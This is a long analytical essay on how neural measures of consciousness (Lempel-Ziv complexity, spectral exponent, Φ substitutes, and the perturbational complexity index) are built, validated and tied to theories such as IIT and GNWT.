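Random noise gets the highest scores of any signal a researcher is likely to record. Ziv proved that, as a string grows, its normalised score approaches the entropy rate of the source, which is the average amount of new information in each symbol. Among binary sources, fair coin tosses have the highest entropy rate. Estevez-Rams and colleagues found that a simple program can construct finite strings that score higher than typical random ones, and that the binary digits of π score the same as random symbols, although a short program can generate those digits. A high score therefore means that the method found little repetition, which can happen whether the string is random or produced by a simple rule.

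A recording of pure electrical noise could thus score higher than one from the brain of someone wide awake. For this reason, *Analysis of the phase transition in the 2D Ising ferromagnet* (2014), a physics paper that uses the method to measure order and disorder, calls the word "complexity" somewhat misleading. In everyday use, "complex" implies rich organisation, which noise lacks.

The metric can still be useful, because brain signals are far from pure noise and, within the range that brains produce, more diverse signals may go with consciousness. *Consciousness and complexity* reviews studies of several complexity measures and finds that they are consistently higher when consciousness is present, including during dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia. But some of those studies compared only group averages, so they do not show how well a measure classifies individuals. The formula also gives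 no reason to expect the pattern to hold in a brain whose activity is disordered in an unfamiliar way.

*Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics* identifies signal complexity with "richness of content", meaning that no short description of the signal exists. The phrase could easily be misread as a claim about rich experience, which would need separate evidence. For example, *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* reports that caffeine makes the EEG of sleepers more complex. Perhaps they dream more vividly, or perhaps caffeine just makes the signal less repetitive, and we can't tell which from the pattern count.

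Part of what Lempel-Ziv complexity detects may be simple lag-1 autocorrelation, which is how closely each reading resembles the one before. Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, first using artificial strings in which each symbol had a fixed chance of differing from the last. As autocorrelation rises from 0.6 to 0.95 in these strings, the share of steps on which the symbol changes falls from 20% to 2.5%, and the theoretical long-run Lempel-Ziv score falls from about 0.72 to about 0.17.

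EEG gave a similar result. In recordings from 51 people doing a task with emotional pictures, stretches with higher autocorrelation had lower Lempel-Ziv scores. In a separate recording of one person at rest, opening the eyes lowered autocorrelation and raised complexity. Montoya and colleagues do not think the two measures are equivalent, since a single autocorrelation value misses more complicated patterns. They recommend checking whether simpler properties of the signal explain a change in complexity before interpreting it more deeply.

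Their evidence doesn't show that Lempel-Ziv complexity is redundant as a measure of consciousness. They filtered the EEG to 8–13 Hz, which removes much of the variety that might have distinguished the measures, and they did not compare conscious with unconscious people. But their advice is sound, because if autocorrelation separated wakefulness from anaesthesia as well as Lempel-Ziv complexity does, there would be little reason to explain the difference by the diversity of experience.

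### The spectral exponent

The spectral exponent comes from ordinary signal analysis. EEG contains fluctuations at many frequencies, and the slow ones are generally stronger. Over a suitable range, power (a measure of a fluctuation's strength) falls roughly in proportion to 1/f^β, where f is the frequency and β is the exponent. Doubling the frequency halves the power when β is 1 and quarters it when β is 2. Researchers find β by plotting power against frequency on logarithmic scales and measuring how steeply the best-fitting straight line falls.

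The line is typically steeper in deep sleep and under the anaesthetic propofol than in wakefulness. A common physiological explanation is that cortical inhibition has increased relative to excitation. Neither the calculation nor this explanation involves a theory of consciousness.

The result still depends on the researcher's choices. The power spectrum is rarely straight, so a line fitted from 1 to 40 cycles per second may have a different slope from one fitted from 30 to 45. Rhythms such as the alpha rhythm, at around 10 cycles per second, produce bumps that the researcher has to remove or fit separately. Muscle activity in the scalp adds power at high frequencies and can make the line shallower, which could make an unconscious patient's recording look more like an awake person's.

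The spectral exponent and Lempel-Ziv complexity have different origins, but they are not independent. When slow fluctuations dominate a signal, its spectrum is steep. Neighbouring readings also resemble each other, so there are fewer new patterns to count and Lempel-Ziv complexity is lower. If both metrics change under anaesthesia, they may reflect a single change in the signal.

### A measure borrowed from physics

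Du and Huang (2025), in *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, base their measure on the response function, a concept from statistical physics that describes how much a system's behaviour changes after a slight disturbance. In their earlier simulations of neural networks, this response was greatest near the boundary between orderly and chaotic activity. They suggest that a conscious brain operates near that boundary and that a strong response may be necessary for consciousness.

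They used recordings from 128 electrodes on the surface of a monkey's brain while the animal was awake, under anaesthesia and recovering. For each two-second segment, they trained an artificial neural network with one unit per electrode to predict the next reading from the current one. They then applied a tiny constant input to every unit and measured how much the network's average activity changed. They repeated this with inputs of different sizes. The response function was the slope of the line relating the change in activity to the size of the input.

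The slope was smaller under anaesthesia than in wakefulness or recovery. However, Du and Huang disturbed only the artificial network fitted to the monkey's brain activity, not the brain itself. The network predicted the next reading well, but when they let it run on its own for 200 steps, its activity drifted away from the recording. They attribute this drift to chaos in brain activity, which is possible, but it still shows that good short-term predictions do not guarantee that the network responds to a disturbance as the brain would.

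The detailed results come from one animal, although Du and Huang report the same conclusions from other parts of the dataset. The measure needs wider testing before anyone could use it on patients. It was borrowed from physics, independently of IIT and GNWT, but it still carries a theoretical commitment because it relies on the hypothesis that consciousness requires activity near the edge of chaos.

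### Why nobody can calculate Φ for a brain

To compute Φ, one imagines each way of cutting a system into parts and measures how much the parts affect each other. Φ is the lowest of these values, and *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* calls the cut that gives it the "cruelest cut" (Tegmark, 2016). If the system consists of two independent halves, Φ is zero because the halves don't affect each other.

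Finding that cut means comparing all the possible cuts. A system of eight elements can be divided into two parts in 127 ways, or in 4,139 ways if more than two parts are allowed. A system of 128 elements, one for each electrode in the monkey experiment, can be divided into two parts in about 1.7 × 10³⁸ ways, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. Later versions of IIT require even more calculation, because they also involve examining every subset of the system.

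The data needed to calculate the 2008 version of Φ for a brain are unavailable, so faster computers alone would not be enough. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, explain that this version treats all possible past states of a system as equally likely. Calculating it therefore requires knowing what the system would do from each state. An experimenter could test all 256 states of a system with eight on-off elements, but nobody could put a brain into every possible state. For continuous signals such as voltages, there is generally no unique way to make all states equally likely.

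Practical substitutes for IIT's measure use the states the brain actually passes through. Mediano and colleagues describe the result as "a measure not of mechanism, but of dynamics". This is a substantial change because IIT identifies consciousness with causal structure, including what would happen in states the system never enters.

One substitute, whole-minus-sum integrated information, is the information that the whole system's present carries about its past, minus the sum of the information that each part's present carries about that part's own past. It can be negative. Suppose two parts are always in the same state, and each carries one bit of information about its own past. The whole also carries only one bit, because the parts duplicate each other, so the measure is 1 − 2, or −1. A negative value makes sense as a sign of duplication but not as an amount of integration.

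### Why the substitutes disagree

There are many other ways to define a substitute. Tegmark classified them by how they approximate the system as separate parts (5 options), which probability distributions they compare (12 options) and how they measure the difference between those distributions (7 options), for a total of 420 combinations. Tegmark reduced these to a handful by requiring attractive properties, such as never being negative and being zero when the parts are independent. These requirements are reasonable, but they concern what integration should mean and could not have come from brain recordings.

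Mediano and colleagues compared six measures on simulated networks in which each element's activity depended on the previous activity of the elements connected to it, plus random noise. Five of the measures are substitutes for Φ. The sixth, causal density, is the average flow of information between pairs of elements.

In the simplest network, two elements influenced each other with fixed strength, and the researchers gradually made the noise reaching them more similar. This made the elements behave more alike without strengthening their connection. Whether integration appeared to rise, fall or stay the same depended on the measure. Integrated stochastic interaction rose without limit, while geometric integrated information did not change. Causal density and two other measures fell to zero, and whole-minus-sum integrated information became negative.

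In EEG, several electrodes can pick up the same source because electrical activity spreads through the skull. A measure that rises with shared noise could be high because of this overlap, even without integration in the brain.

The measures agreed somewhat better on networks of eight elements. All six ranked a fully connected network lowest of six designs, and four ranked a one-way ring highest. But no two measures agreed consistently across all the tests. Three measures (causal density, integrated synergy and a measure based on decoding past states) behaved most like measures of integration combined with independence between parts, and Mediano and colleagues recommend developing those further. They also warn against treating any of the six as an approximation of Φ.

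The simulations show that "integrated information" is too vague a description for a result. If one substitute measure falls under anaesthesia and another does not, the difference may tell us more about how the measures are defined than about IIT. The simulations were small and used simplified dynamics, so they do not show which measure would work best on patients.

Researchers have also proposed Lempel-Ziv complexity as an approximation of Φ, but the two can differ widely. If every electrode recorded independent random noise, Lempel-Ziv complexity would be near its maximum, while Φ for a system of independent parts would be zero.

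### Which choices favour a theory?

Data alone do not settle the following choices, though data can show how much each one affects the result.

| Metric | Scale | Frequency band | Threshold | Normalisation | Recording site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Window length, sampling rate, one channel or several | Broad or narrow filter | Mean, median or another rule | Length formula or shuffled copy | Which electrodes to include |
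| Spectral exponent | Window length | Range over which to fit the line | Rule for identifying bumps | Whether to express power relative to the total, which leaves the slope unchanged | Which electrodes to include or average |
| Response function | Segment length, one network unit per electrode | Which frequencies to keep before fitting | None for the signal, but a limit on the size of the disturbance | How to standardise each channel | Which brain areas to model |
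| Substitutes for Φ | What counts as an element, and the time between past and present | Which frequencies to keep before the calculation | Needed only if the version uses discrete states | Correction for cuts into unequal parts | Which areas count as the system |

Recording site is the choice most likely to favour a theory, since GNWT gives a reason to prefer frontal electrodes and IIT a reason to prefer posterior ones. If only the front of a patient's brain is damaged, the two sites might give very different Lempel-Ziv scores. Averaging the scores from both sites avoids an obvious bias, but the result may describe neither area well.

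The site can also affect results for reasons unrelated to that dispute. *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity* (2017) describes a patient who lost consciousness during generalised epileptic seizures. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of activity around 5 cycles per second fell during the seizures, and the fall was clearer with sensors over both hemispheres than with sensors over the right hemisphere alone.

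Spatial scale matters particularly for IIT, according to which consciousness belongs to a definite set of units at the scale of space and time where Φ is greatest. An EEG electrode records the combined activity of a very large number of neurons, which may not be the right scale. A workspace theorist looking for communication between distant regions has less reason to worry about this.

The choice of frequency band is usually technical, but not always. If a theory links consciousness to fast rhythms, as the 40 Hz hypothesis did, a filter that removes fast activity also removes the evidence for that theory.

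The choice of threshold and normalisation is almost entirely technical, since no major theory of consciousness predicts that the median is a better threshold than the mean. It can still change the result. *Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'* (2013) urges caution because the Lempel-Ziv score depends on the threshold, the sampling interval and the length of the recording. In one EEG example in *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches* (2013), a version based on the rank order of successive readings detected changes that standard Lempel-Ziv complexity missed. Researchers could make a weak metric look good, without favouring any theory, by trying several thresholds and reporting only the best result.

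Choosing what to measure can also involve theory. According to Tegmark, it is fairly uncontroversial that a conscious system must be integrated, but highly controversial that integration is enough. A measure of integration could therefore rely on little theory if a doctor used it only to check a requirement that rival theories share. Using it to measure the amount of consciousness would require assuming something much closer to IIT.

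### One scale or several?

Any single score places all patients on one scale, but conscious states may vary along more than one dimension. Doctors already use two axes, which *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness* describes as wakefulness and awareness. These usually rise and fall together in healthy people, but a patient in a vegetative state can be awake without showing any sign of awareness.

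According to *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (Páleník, 2024), the idea of levels of consciousness rests on two assumptions. The first is that at least some changes in experience are changes in consciousness itself. Someone who rejects this can say that people are either conscious or not, and that all other differences are in perception, attention, thought or memory. The second is that changes in consciousness can be arranged along a graded dimension.

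Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that global states of consciousness differ along several dimensions. Some concern the range of experiences a person can have, and others concern how far the person can use those experiences to reason, act and report. In the psychedelic state, for example, perception and imagination may become more vivid while attention and self-control get worse. Lempel-Ziv complexity tends to rise in this state, but this doesn't show that the person is more conscious overall.

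Brain recordings don't determine how much weight to give vividness and control, but the weights can change which state scores higher. Suppose one state scores 8 for vividness and 3 for control, while another scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, both total 11. Doubling the weight of vividness puts the first ahead by 19 to 16, and doubling the weight of control puts the second ahead by 17 to 14.

The philosopher Andrew Lee has pointed out that some comparisons are still meaningful. Health also depends on several things, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, but a person who does worse on all of them is less healthy however we weight them. Similarly, a heavily sedated patient might be lower than an alert one on every dimension of consciousness. Only some pairs of states would then be impossible to rank. But if consciousness had a very large number of dimensions, almost no two states could be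 ranked this way.

Páleník notes that IIT is the only major theory that features a quantity of consciousness prominently. Reading a score as an amount of consciousness therefore suits IIT better than its rivals. But Φ is not what doctors usually mean by a level of consciousness, since IIT implies that a simple grid of logic gates could have a very high Φ while doing nothing useful.

The alternative to a single score is a profile of each patient. Páleník describes an EEG protocol with eight tasks, including detecting irregular sound patterns and hearing one's own name. Combining the results made it easier to distinguish vegetative from minimally conscious patients and showed which abilities each patient retained, which could help with treatment and communication. But the tasks may measure separate cognitive abilities rather than separate dimensions of consciousness.

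A profile avoids combining its dimensions into one number, but someone still has to choose the dimensions, which is at least as hard as choosing the weights. For example, studies have found lower signal complexity in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and in people with anorexia. This could reflect a difference in some aspect of their experience, or a difference in brain structure or cognition unrelated to consciousness. Páleník sees no agreed way to decide between these explanations.

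A single score may be good enough for some purposes. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* is sympathetic to the multidimensional view but also stresses the practical value of simple principles. A doctor who only wants to know whether a patient is conscious needs a cut-off that separates conscious from unconscious people, not a ranking of every conscious state. But a patient might have lost most of what the score measures and still be conscious in some other way. For example, a patient who feels pain but little else could fall below a cut-off based on healthy people, whose experience is much more varied.

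## Is the perturbational complexity index tied to integrated information theory?

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the clearest test of whether a measure can become independent of the theory that inspired it. Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory (IIT), co-authored both the paper that introduced PCI and its main validation study. Yet a doctor can calculate PCI without reference to IIT, and PCI has an unusually good clinical record.

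### From a magnetic pulse to a matrix

Measuring PCI starts with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and induces a current in a small area of cortex. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. A single response is hard to distinguish from background activity, so researchers average the responses to many pulses, typically more than 100 according to Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. Ziemann and colleagues also consider a navigation system essential for patients with brain lesions, because a pulse to badly damaged cortex may produce no response at all.

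Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the index in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They used 60 electrodes and analysed the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. They first estimated where in the cortex the scalp voltages came from. Many patterns of current could produce the same voltages, so this step relies on a model of the head and a rule for choosing among the patterns.

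They then used a statistical test to find where and when the current differed significantly from its level before the pulse. This gave a matrix with a row for each location and a column for each moment, with 1 for a significant response and 0 otherwise. Finally, they compressed the matrix by Lempel-Ziv counting.

A matrix compresses well if the response stays near the coil, because most rows then contain only zeros. It also compresses well if the response spreads widely but is the same in every area, because the rows then repeat one another. Only a response that spreads and varies from place to place takes many patterns to describe. In one volunteer, PCI was 0.51 during wakefulness. During deep sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief local response, while a stronger pulse set off a slow wave across much of the cortex. PCI was low both times, at 0.21 and 0.23.

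The pulse also helps with a weakness of pattern counting in spontaneous EEG, where random noise gets the highest scores. Noise unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out in the average, and the statistical test removes much of the rest. Casali and colleagues argue that PCI therefore reflects activity that brain areas cause in one another, with little contribution from noise or muscles. That may be too optimistic about muscles, because the pulse can make scalp muscles twitch, and the twitch comes at the same moment every time, so averaging does not remove it. Ziemann and colleagues describe muscle artefacts as particularly difficult to remove.

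*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) gives a more general reason for using a pulse. Similar patterns of activity can occur in conscious and unconscious brains, but a pulse shows how activity spreads and recombines, which spontaneous activity may not reveal. This reason doesn't depend on IIT, although IIT's emphasis on causal power leads to the same method.

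### The formula

PCI is a normalised count of the patterns in the matrix:

PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns that Lempel-Ziv counting finds, and L is the number of cells in the matrix. H is the source entropy, which depends only on p, the share of cells that contain a 1:

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 when half the cells contain a 1, and it falls as ones become rarer. If 5% of the cells contain a 1, H is about 0.29, so the matrix gets the same score as a matrix in which half do, with about 29% as many patterns. Casali and colleagues included H so that PCI would depend as little as possible on the total amount of activity.

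This correction fails when there is almost no response. Suppose a matrix has a million cells, all 0 except for a single 1 just past the middle. Lempel-Ziv counting gives only three patterns, but H is so small that PCI comes to about 2.8, over four times the highest value that Casali and colleagues recorded in anyone awake. Researchers therefore have to check that the pulse produced a real response before calculating PCI.

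The formula for the perturbational complexity index doesn't include Φ or a search for the minimum information partition, which is used to calculate Φ. IIT influenced the researchers' earlier decision to look for a response that was both widespread and varied. They call these features integration and differentiation, terms used in early versions of IIT.

In 2019, a group that included several of PCI's developers published a faster version called PCI-ST, short for "state transitions". It works directly on the scalp voltages, without estimating where in the cortex they came from. The method reduces the recordings from all the electrodes to a few components. It then measures how much more often each component moves between voltage levels after the pulse than before it, and adds up the differences.

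PCI-ST takes less than a second to compute, while the original takes about four and a half minutes. On the same recordings, the two versions separated conscious from unconscious sessions almost equally well, and their scores correlated at 0.82. PCI-ST doesn't use Lempel-Ziv counting, so the original's success probably doesn't depend on the details of that method. The scales differ greatly, with healthy awake people averaging about 48 on PCI-ST, so a cut-off for one version can't be used for the other.

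### Setting the cut-off

The 2013 paper covered 208 recording sessions with 52 people, of whom 32 were healthy and 20 had brain injuries.

| Group | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol, deep | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Propofol, light | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
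| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Among healthy people, the waking and unconscious values did not overlap. Neither the location nor the strength of the pulse made a significant difference. The two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were fully aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes, scored as high as healthy people who were awake. One person scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

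The gap is much narrower among patients. The highest value in the vegetative group was 0.31, and the lowest in the minimally conscious group was 0.32. Minimally conscious patients show small but definite signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. With six patients in each group, the separation could easily be luck. Casali and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for larger samples. They counted anaesthetised volunteers as unconscious if they did not respond to mild prodding or shaking, but people who don't respond may still be having experiences.

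*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) relied on reports instead. Its benchmark group consisted of 150 people, including some with brain injuries, all of whom could say whether they had been conscious. The conscious cases came from people who were awake, or who had been unresponsive while dreaming or under ketamine anaesthesia but described vivid experiences afterwards. The unconscious cases came from deep sleep and other anaesthetics, after which people reported no experience. The team chose the cut-off that best separated the conscious from the unconscious cases, and it classified every case correctly.

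The result is impressive, but the true error rate is unlikely to be zero. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same people they tested it on, which tends to overstate its accuracy. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, finding no errors in 150 people would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. Most of the benchmark group also had healthy brains, unlike the patients who need the test.

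### What happened in patients

Casarotto and colleagues applied the cut-off to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7%. Nine of the 43 in a vegetative state also scored above it. The team suggests that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not show.

*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports similar results from a separately collected sample, using the same cut-off. In this sample, 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative patients scored above the cut-off. Across the two studies, 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients (94%) and 13 of 54 vegetative patients (24%) did so. The replication is small but valuable, because the researchers could not adjust the cut-off to suit their own data. In *Dissociations between spontaneous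 EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues also found high PCI in every minimally conscious patient they studied, including some whose resting EEG was inconclusive.

These studies establish PCI's sensitivity much better than its specificity. The minimally conscious patients had shown signs of awareness, so the researchers could tell when PCI had missed a patient. When a vegetative patient scores high, nobody knows whether the patient has hidden consciousness or the result is a false positive. It is unclear whether PCI is as specific in injured brains as it was in the benchmark group. If it is, nearly all 13 high-scoring vegetative patients were conscious or capable of consciousness.

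The way researchers combine sites could also produce false positives. They usually stimulate several sites and, as *Thermodynamics of consciousness* explains, keep the highest PCI as the final score. This helps because a pulse to damaged tissue can give a low score in a conscious patient. But each site is another chance to exceed the cut-off by accident. If an unconscious patient had a 2% chance of a false positive at each of four sites, and the errors were independent, the overall chance would be about 8%. Setting the cut-off from the highest scores of healthy people reduces this problem, provided researchers test them at as many sites as the patients.

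Patients' later recovery provides evidence about PCI that does not come from healthy brains. In the 2016 study, vegetative patients with high PCI were more likely than the others to eventually recover consciousness. Negro and Mudrik call PCI's performance in predicting recovery "outstanding", citing a 2023 paper by Rosanova and colleagues.

However, PCI could predict recovery by measuring the health of the cortex without detecting consciousness. A patient with well-preserved cortex may be more likely to wake up later even if they are completely unconscious during the test. Recovery is therefore only partial evidence that the patient was conscious when PCI was high.

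*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) proposes a physiological explanation for low scores, in which cortical neurons briefly fall silent as they do in deep sleep. A pulse activates the cortex, the neurons fall silent, and the chain of responses stops before it can become complex. Supporters of IIT and GNWT can both accept this explanation. It also implies that some patients with low scores may have living cortex that keeps falling silent, so a low score need not mean that the loss is permanent.

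An American guideline on disorders of consciousness that last at least 28 days judged it possible that PCI can distinguish minimally conscious from vegetative patients, but did not find moderate or strong evidence for any diagnostic procedure. Studies at several hospitals are now testing PCI at the bedside, including in intensive care. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) looks for comparable information in brain activity without a magnetic pulse, which would make testing much easier if it proved as accurate.

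### Does a validated measure still depend on its origin?

Negro and Mudrik think that PCI's validity now rests more on its practical success than on IIT. The 2026 review *Integrated information theory* says that it is hard to imagine anyone developing PCI without at least some version of IIT. Both claims can be true, because the first is about why we should trust PCI and the second is about how it was invented. Similarly, August Kekulé said that a daydream of a snake biting its tail had suggested the ring structure of benzene to him, and chemists accept the structure without having any view about the dream.

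IIT's role in PCI's origin slightly strengthens the case for PCI, even for someone who thinks IIT is false. If researchers had tried a thousand formulas on the same recordings and published the one that best separated wakefulness from sleep, its success might have been an accident of those recordings. PCI's developers had a reason, from IIT, to expect a particular kind of response before they wrote the formula. The advantage is partial because 57 of the 208 sessions in the 2013 paper came from experiments the group had already published. Those experiments had shown that responses during unconsciousness were either local or stereotyped, and the team designed a formula that gives a low score in both cases.

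PCI's origin could still be a problem if it influenced the validation. Researchers who expect complexity to track consciousness might be quicker to look for technical faults when someone awake scores low than when someone asleep does. Several of PCI's developers, including Tononi, also worked on the 2016 study. This overlap makes replication by other teams more important, though it is not evidence of bias, and a fixed cut-off leaves less room for bias.

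Theory comes back in when people say what PCI measures. Casali and colleagues call it an index of the level of consciousness and take the intermediate scores under light sedation as a sign that it tracks graded changes. The volunteers in that condition responded only to loud or repeated calls of their name or to mild prodding. They may have been less conscious than when fully awake, or equally conscious but slower and less attentive, or drifting in and out of consciousness between pulses. The third possibility is a particular problem because PCI averages over many pulses. A doctor who uses the cut-off only to judge whether a patient is conscious can leave this open, but interpreting 0.39 as less consciousness than 0.55 requires an argument beyond the clinical record.

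### Does PCI's success support IIT?

IIT led its supporters to expect that a measure like PCI would work, and PCI did work. How much this counts in IIT's favour depends on how surprising the result would have been if IIT were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with 20% confidence in IIT and thinks PCI had a 90% chance of success if IIT is true. If they think PCI had an 80% chance of success even if IIT is false, its success should raise their confidence in IIT only to about 22%. If they think that chance was 30%, their confidence should rise to about 43%.

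The alternatives also seem to predict something similar. Negro and Mudrik note that PCI is compatible with other theories on which consciousness requires widespread connectivity in space and time. They cite, among others, Jean-Pierre Changeux, who helped develop workspace theory. If a conscious brain can broadcast information widely, as GNWT holds, a pulse should set off a response that reaches many areas, and specialised areas should respond differently from one another.

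However, PCI fits GNWT only loosely. A TMS pulse usually produces a strong EEG response without the person experiencing anything in particular, so the response can't be the broadcast of a conscious content. A workspace theorist has to say that PCI tests whether the broadcasting pathways are working. The timing is also earlier than one might expect from the theory. In the 2013 data, the scores of conscious and unconscious people diverged fastest between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the pulse, well before a typical P3b. Supporters of recurrent processing theory could say that this timing better suits their emphasis on feedback.

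IIT also deserves some credit because its supporters made the prediction in advance, and it is easy to decide after seeing a result that one's theory predicted it. The 80% in the example may therefore be too generous to the alternatives, but 30% is probably too low, since many theories hold that consciousness depends on communication between cortical areas.

The review *Integrated information theory* distinguishes a strong version of the theory, which identifies consciousness everywhere with the theory's own quantities, from a weak version, which is limited to finding explanatory correlates of consciousness in particular experimental settings. According to the review, PCI's results are equally compatible with both versions and do not strongly test the theory's distinctive claims. The results support the idea that, in humans, consciousness goes with cortical activity that is integrated and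 differentiated. They offer hardly any support for the further claim that consciousness *is* integrated cause-effect structure, because someone could reject that claim and still expect the same PCI scores.

PCI and Φ could differ greatly in a network whose signals travel only forwards, through branches with different delays. A pulse at one end could set off a long and varied response, so the network's PCI might be high. According to IIT, its Φ would be zero, because without feedback the network does not affect itself as a whole. Real cortex is full of feedback, so the two quantities may well rise and fall together in patients. But we can't tell from PCI's record whether consciousness depends on feedback, which only Φ requires.

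The review goes further and says that PCI's results validate IIT's axioms of information and integration. That seems too strong. The axioms are claims about what experience is like, and people are supposed to recognise their truth by reflecting on their own experience. PCI's success shows that looking for corresponding properties in the brain was fruitful, but someone could accept all the recordings and still deny that every experience is unified.

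### Do complexity measures from rival camps converge?

Another argument for PCI's independence from IIT is that researchers with other theories have arrived at similar measures. *Consciousness and complexity*, a 2021 review by Sarasso and colleagues, makes this argument most fully. They searched PubMed for human studies that applied complexity-related measures to brain signals and found 182, covering sleep, anaesthesia, seizures, brain injury and drug-induced states. The link between complexity and consciousness held in every study that compared the presence of consciousness with its absence. According to the review, researchers with different theories proposed most of these measures independently.

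Other measures track consciousness less consistently. The brain's energy use falls in deep sleep and anaesthesia, but rises when people lose consciousness in generalised seizures. Large, slow delta waves are typical of unconsciousness, but they can also appear in conscious people who have taken atropine and in some conscious children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. Sarasso and colleagues reasonably find it striking that complexity has tracked consciousness across so many conditions.

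We should also be a little suspicious of unanimity in a literature, since researchers may not publish a complexity measure that fails. The search terms selected studies of complexity, so we cannot tell from the review whether an equally thorough search for another kind of measure would have found as much agreement. The review also defines the absence of consciousness as the absence of any report or reliable behavioural sign, so a study that finds low complexity in a patient who has experiences but cannot show them counts as a success. PCI's own founding papers are among the 182, and five of the review's six authors helped to develop or test PCI.

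Sarasso and colleagues say that the measures arose independently, but also that they share a common core, the combination of integration and differentiation, which they trace to theoretical work from more than 20 years earlier. Tononi and Gerald Edelman developed that idea in the late 1990s, before IIT existed. If the measures derive from it, their agreement is less surprising than it would be if rival theorists had reached the same idea separately. Still, the idea assumes much less than IIT does, and supporters of several theories can accept it. The convergence therefore supports a theory-light reading of PCI better than it supports the claim that PCI needs no theory.

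For a doctor who wants to combine two tests, whether the tests share an origin matters less than whether they misclassify the same patients. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 unresponsive patients are conscious, and that each test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The first test is positive for 270 of the 300 conscious patients and 70 of the 700 unconscious ones, so a patient with a positive result has a 79% chance of being conscious.

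If the tests make their mistakes independently, the second is also positive for 243 of the 270 conscious patients and for only 7 of the 70 unconscious ones, so two positive results make consciousness about 97% probable. If the tests are fully redundant, the second is positive for the same 340 patients as the first, and the probability stays at 79%. In one intermediate case, the second test repeats half of the first one's false positives and is positive for 95% of the conscious patients the first one found, which makes the probability about 88%.

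Two tests are independent in this sense if, among conscious patients and likewise among unconscious ones, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Two good independent tests will still usually agree, because both track consciousness. PCI and PCI-ST are far from independent because they analyse the same responses to the same pulses, so a high score on one adds little evidence to a high score on the other.

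Measures developed by supporters of rival theories can have the same problem. Strong slow waves tend to lower Lempel-Ziv complexity and steepen the spectrum, and the periods of neuronal silence that accompany them can cut short the brain's response to a pulse. If an injury produced slow waves without ending experience, several complexity measures might all wrongly suggest unconsciousness, whatever theories their inventors held. Agreement between PCI and another measure also doesn't independently confirm PCI if researchers developed the other measure to match it.

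A test that asks the patient to imagine playing tennis is more likely to make different mistakes from PCI because, unlike PCI, it depends on language and attention. Researchers can study people who can report afterwards to check how often two tests are both wrong about the same person. But the overlap may be different in injured brains, and measuring it there would require knowing which unresponsive patients are conscious.

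## How can a measure be validated when experience cannot be observed from outside?

Researchers cannot observe an unresponsive patient's experience to check a metric against it. Healthy volunteers can say what they experienced, but researchers still observe only what the volunteers say. To know that a neural metric tracks consciousness, researchers seem to need another way of knowing who is conscious, which would also have to be validated.

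Philosophers of science call this the problem of coordination. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel describes it as the problem of knowing whether a procedure measures the intended quantity, which is a question of validity rather than accuracy. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high are inaccurate, but they still measure weight. A device that responded only to height would not measure weight, even though its readings would correlate with weight because taller people tend to be heavier.

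Michel suspects that the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), which is popular in consciousness research, is not a valid measure of consciousness. People use it to rate what they saw in four steps, from no experience to a clear one. Researchers often take a higher rating to mean a higher level of consciousness of the stimulus. But someone could be fully conscious of a faint, blurred shape and rightly give it a low rating. Brain activity that rises with the ratings might then be a correlate of sharp vision rather than of consciousness. People do tend to choose the lowest rating when they can only guess what they were shown, and higher ratings when they can tell. But this doesn't show that the scale measures consciousness, because a sharper image would also be easier to identify.

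### How thermometers improved

Scientists faced the same problem with temperature, and Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they dealt with it. They first judged temperature by touch. The first instruments, thermoscopes, showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, and scientists trusted them because the readings usually matched what people felt.

Michel explains in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* how people could come to trust a thermoscope over touch. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. The water can't be both, so touch must be wrong for at least one hand. Thermoscopes, which did not have this fault, did as well as touch in ordinary cases and better in this one, where people already had a reason to distrust touch.

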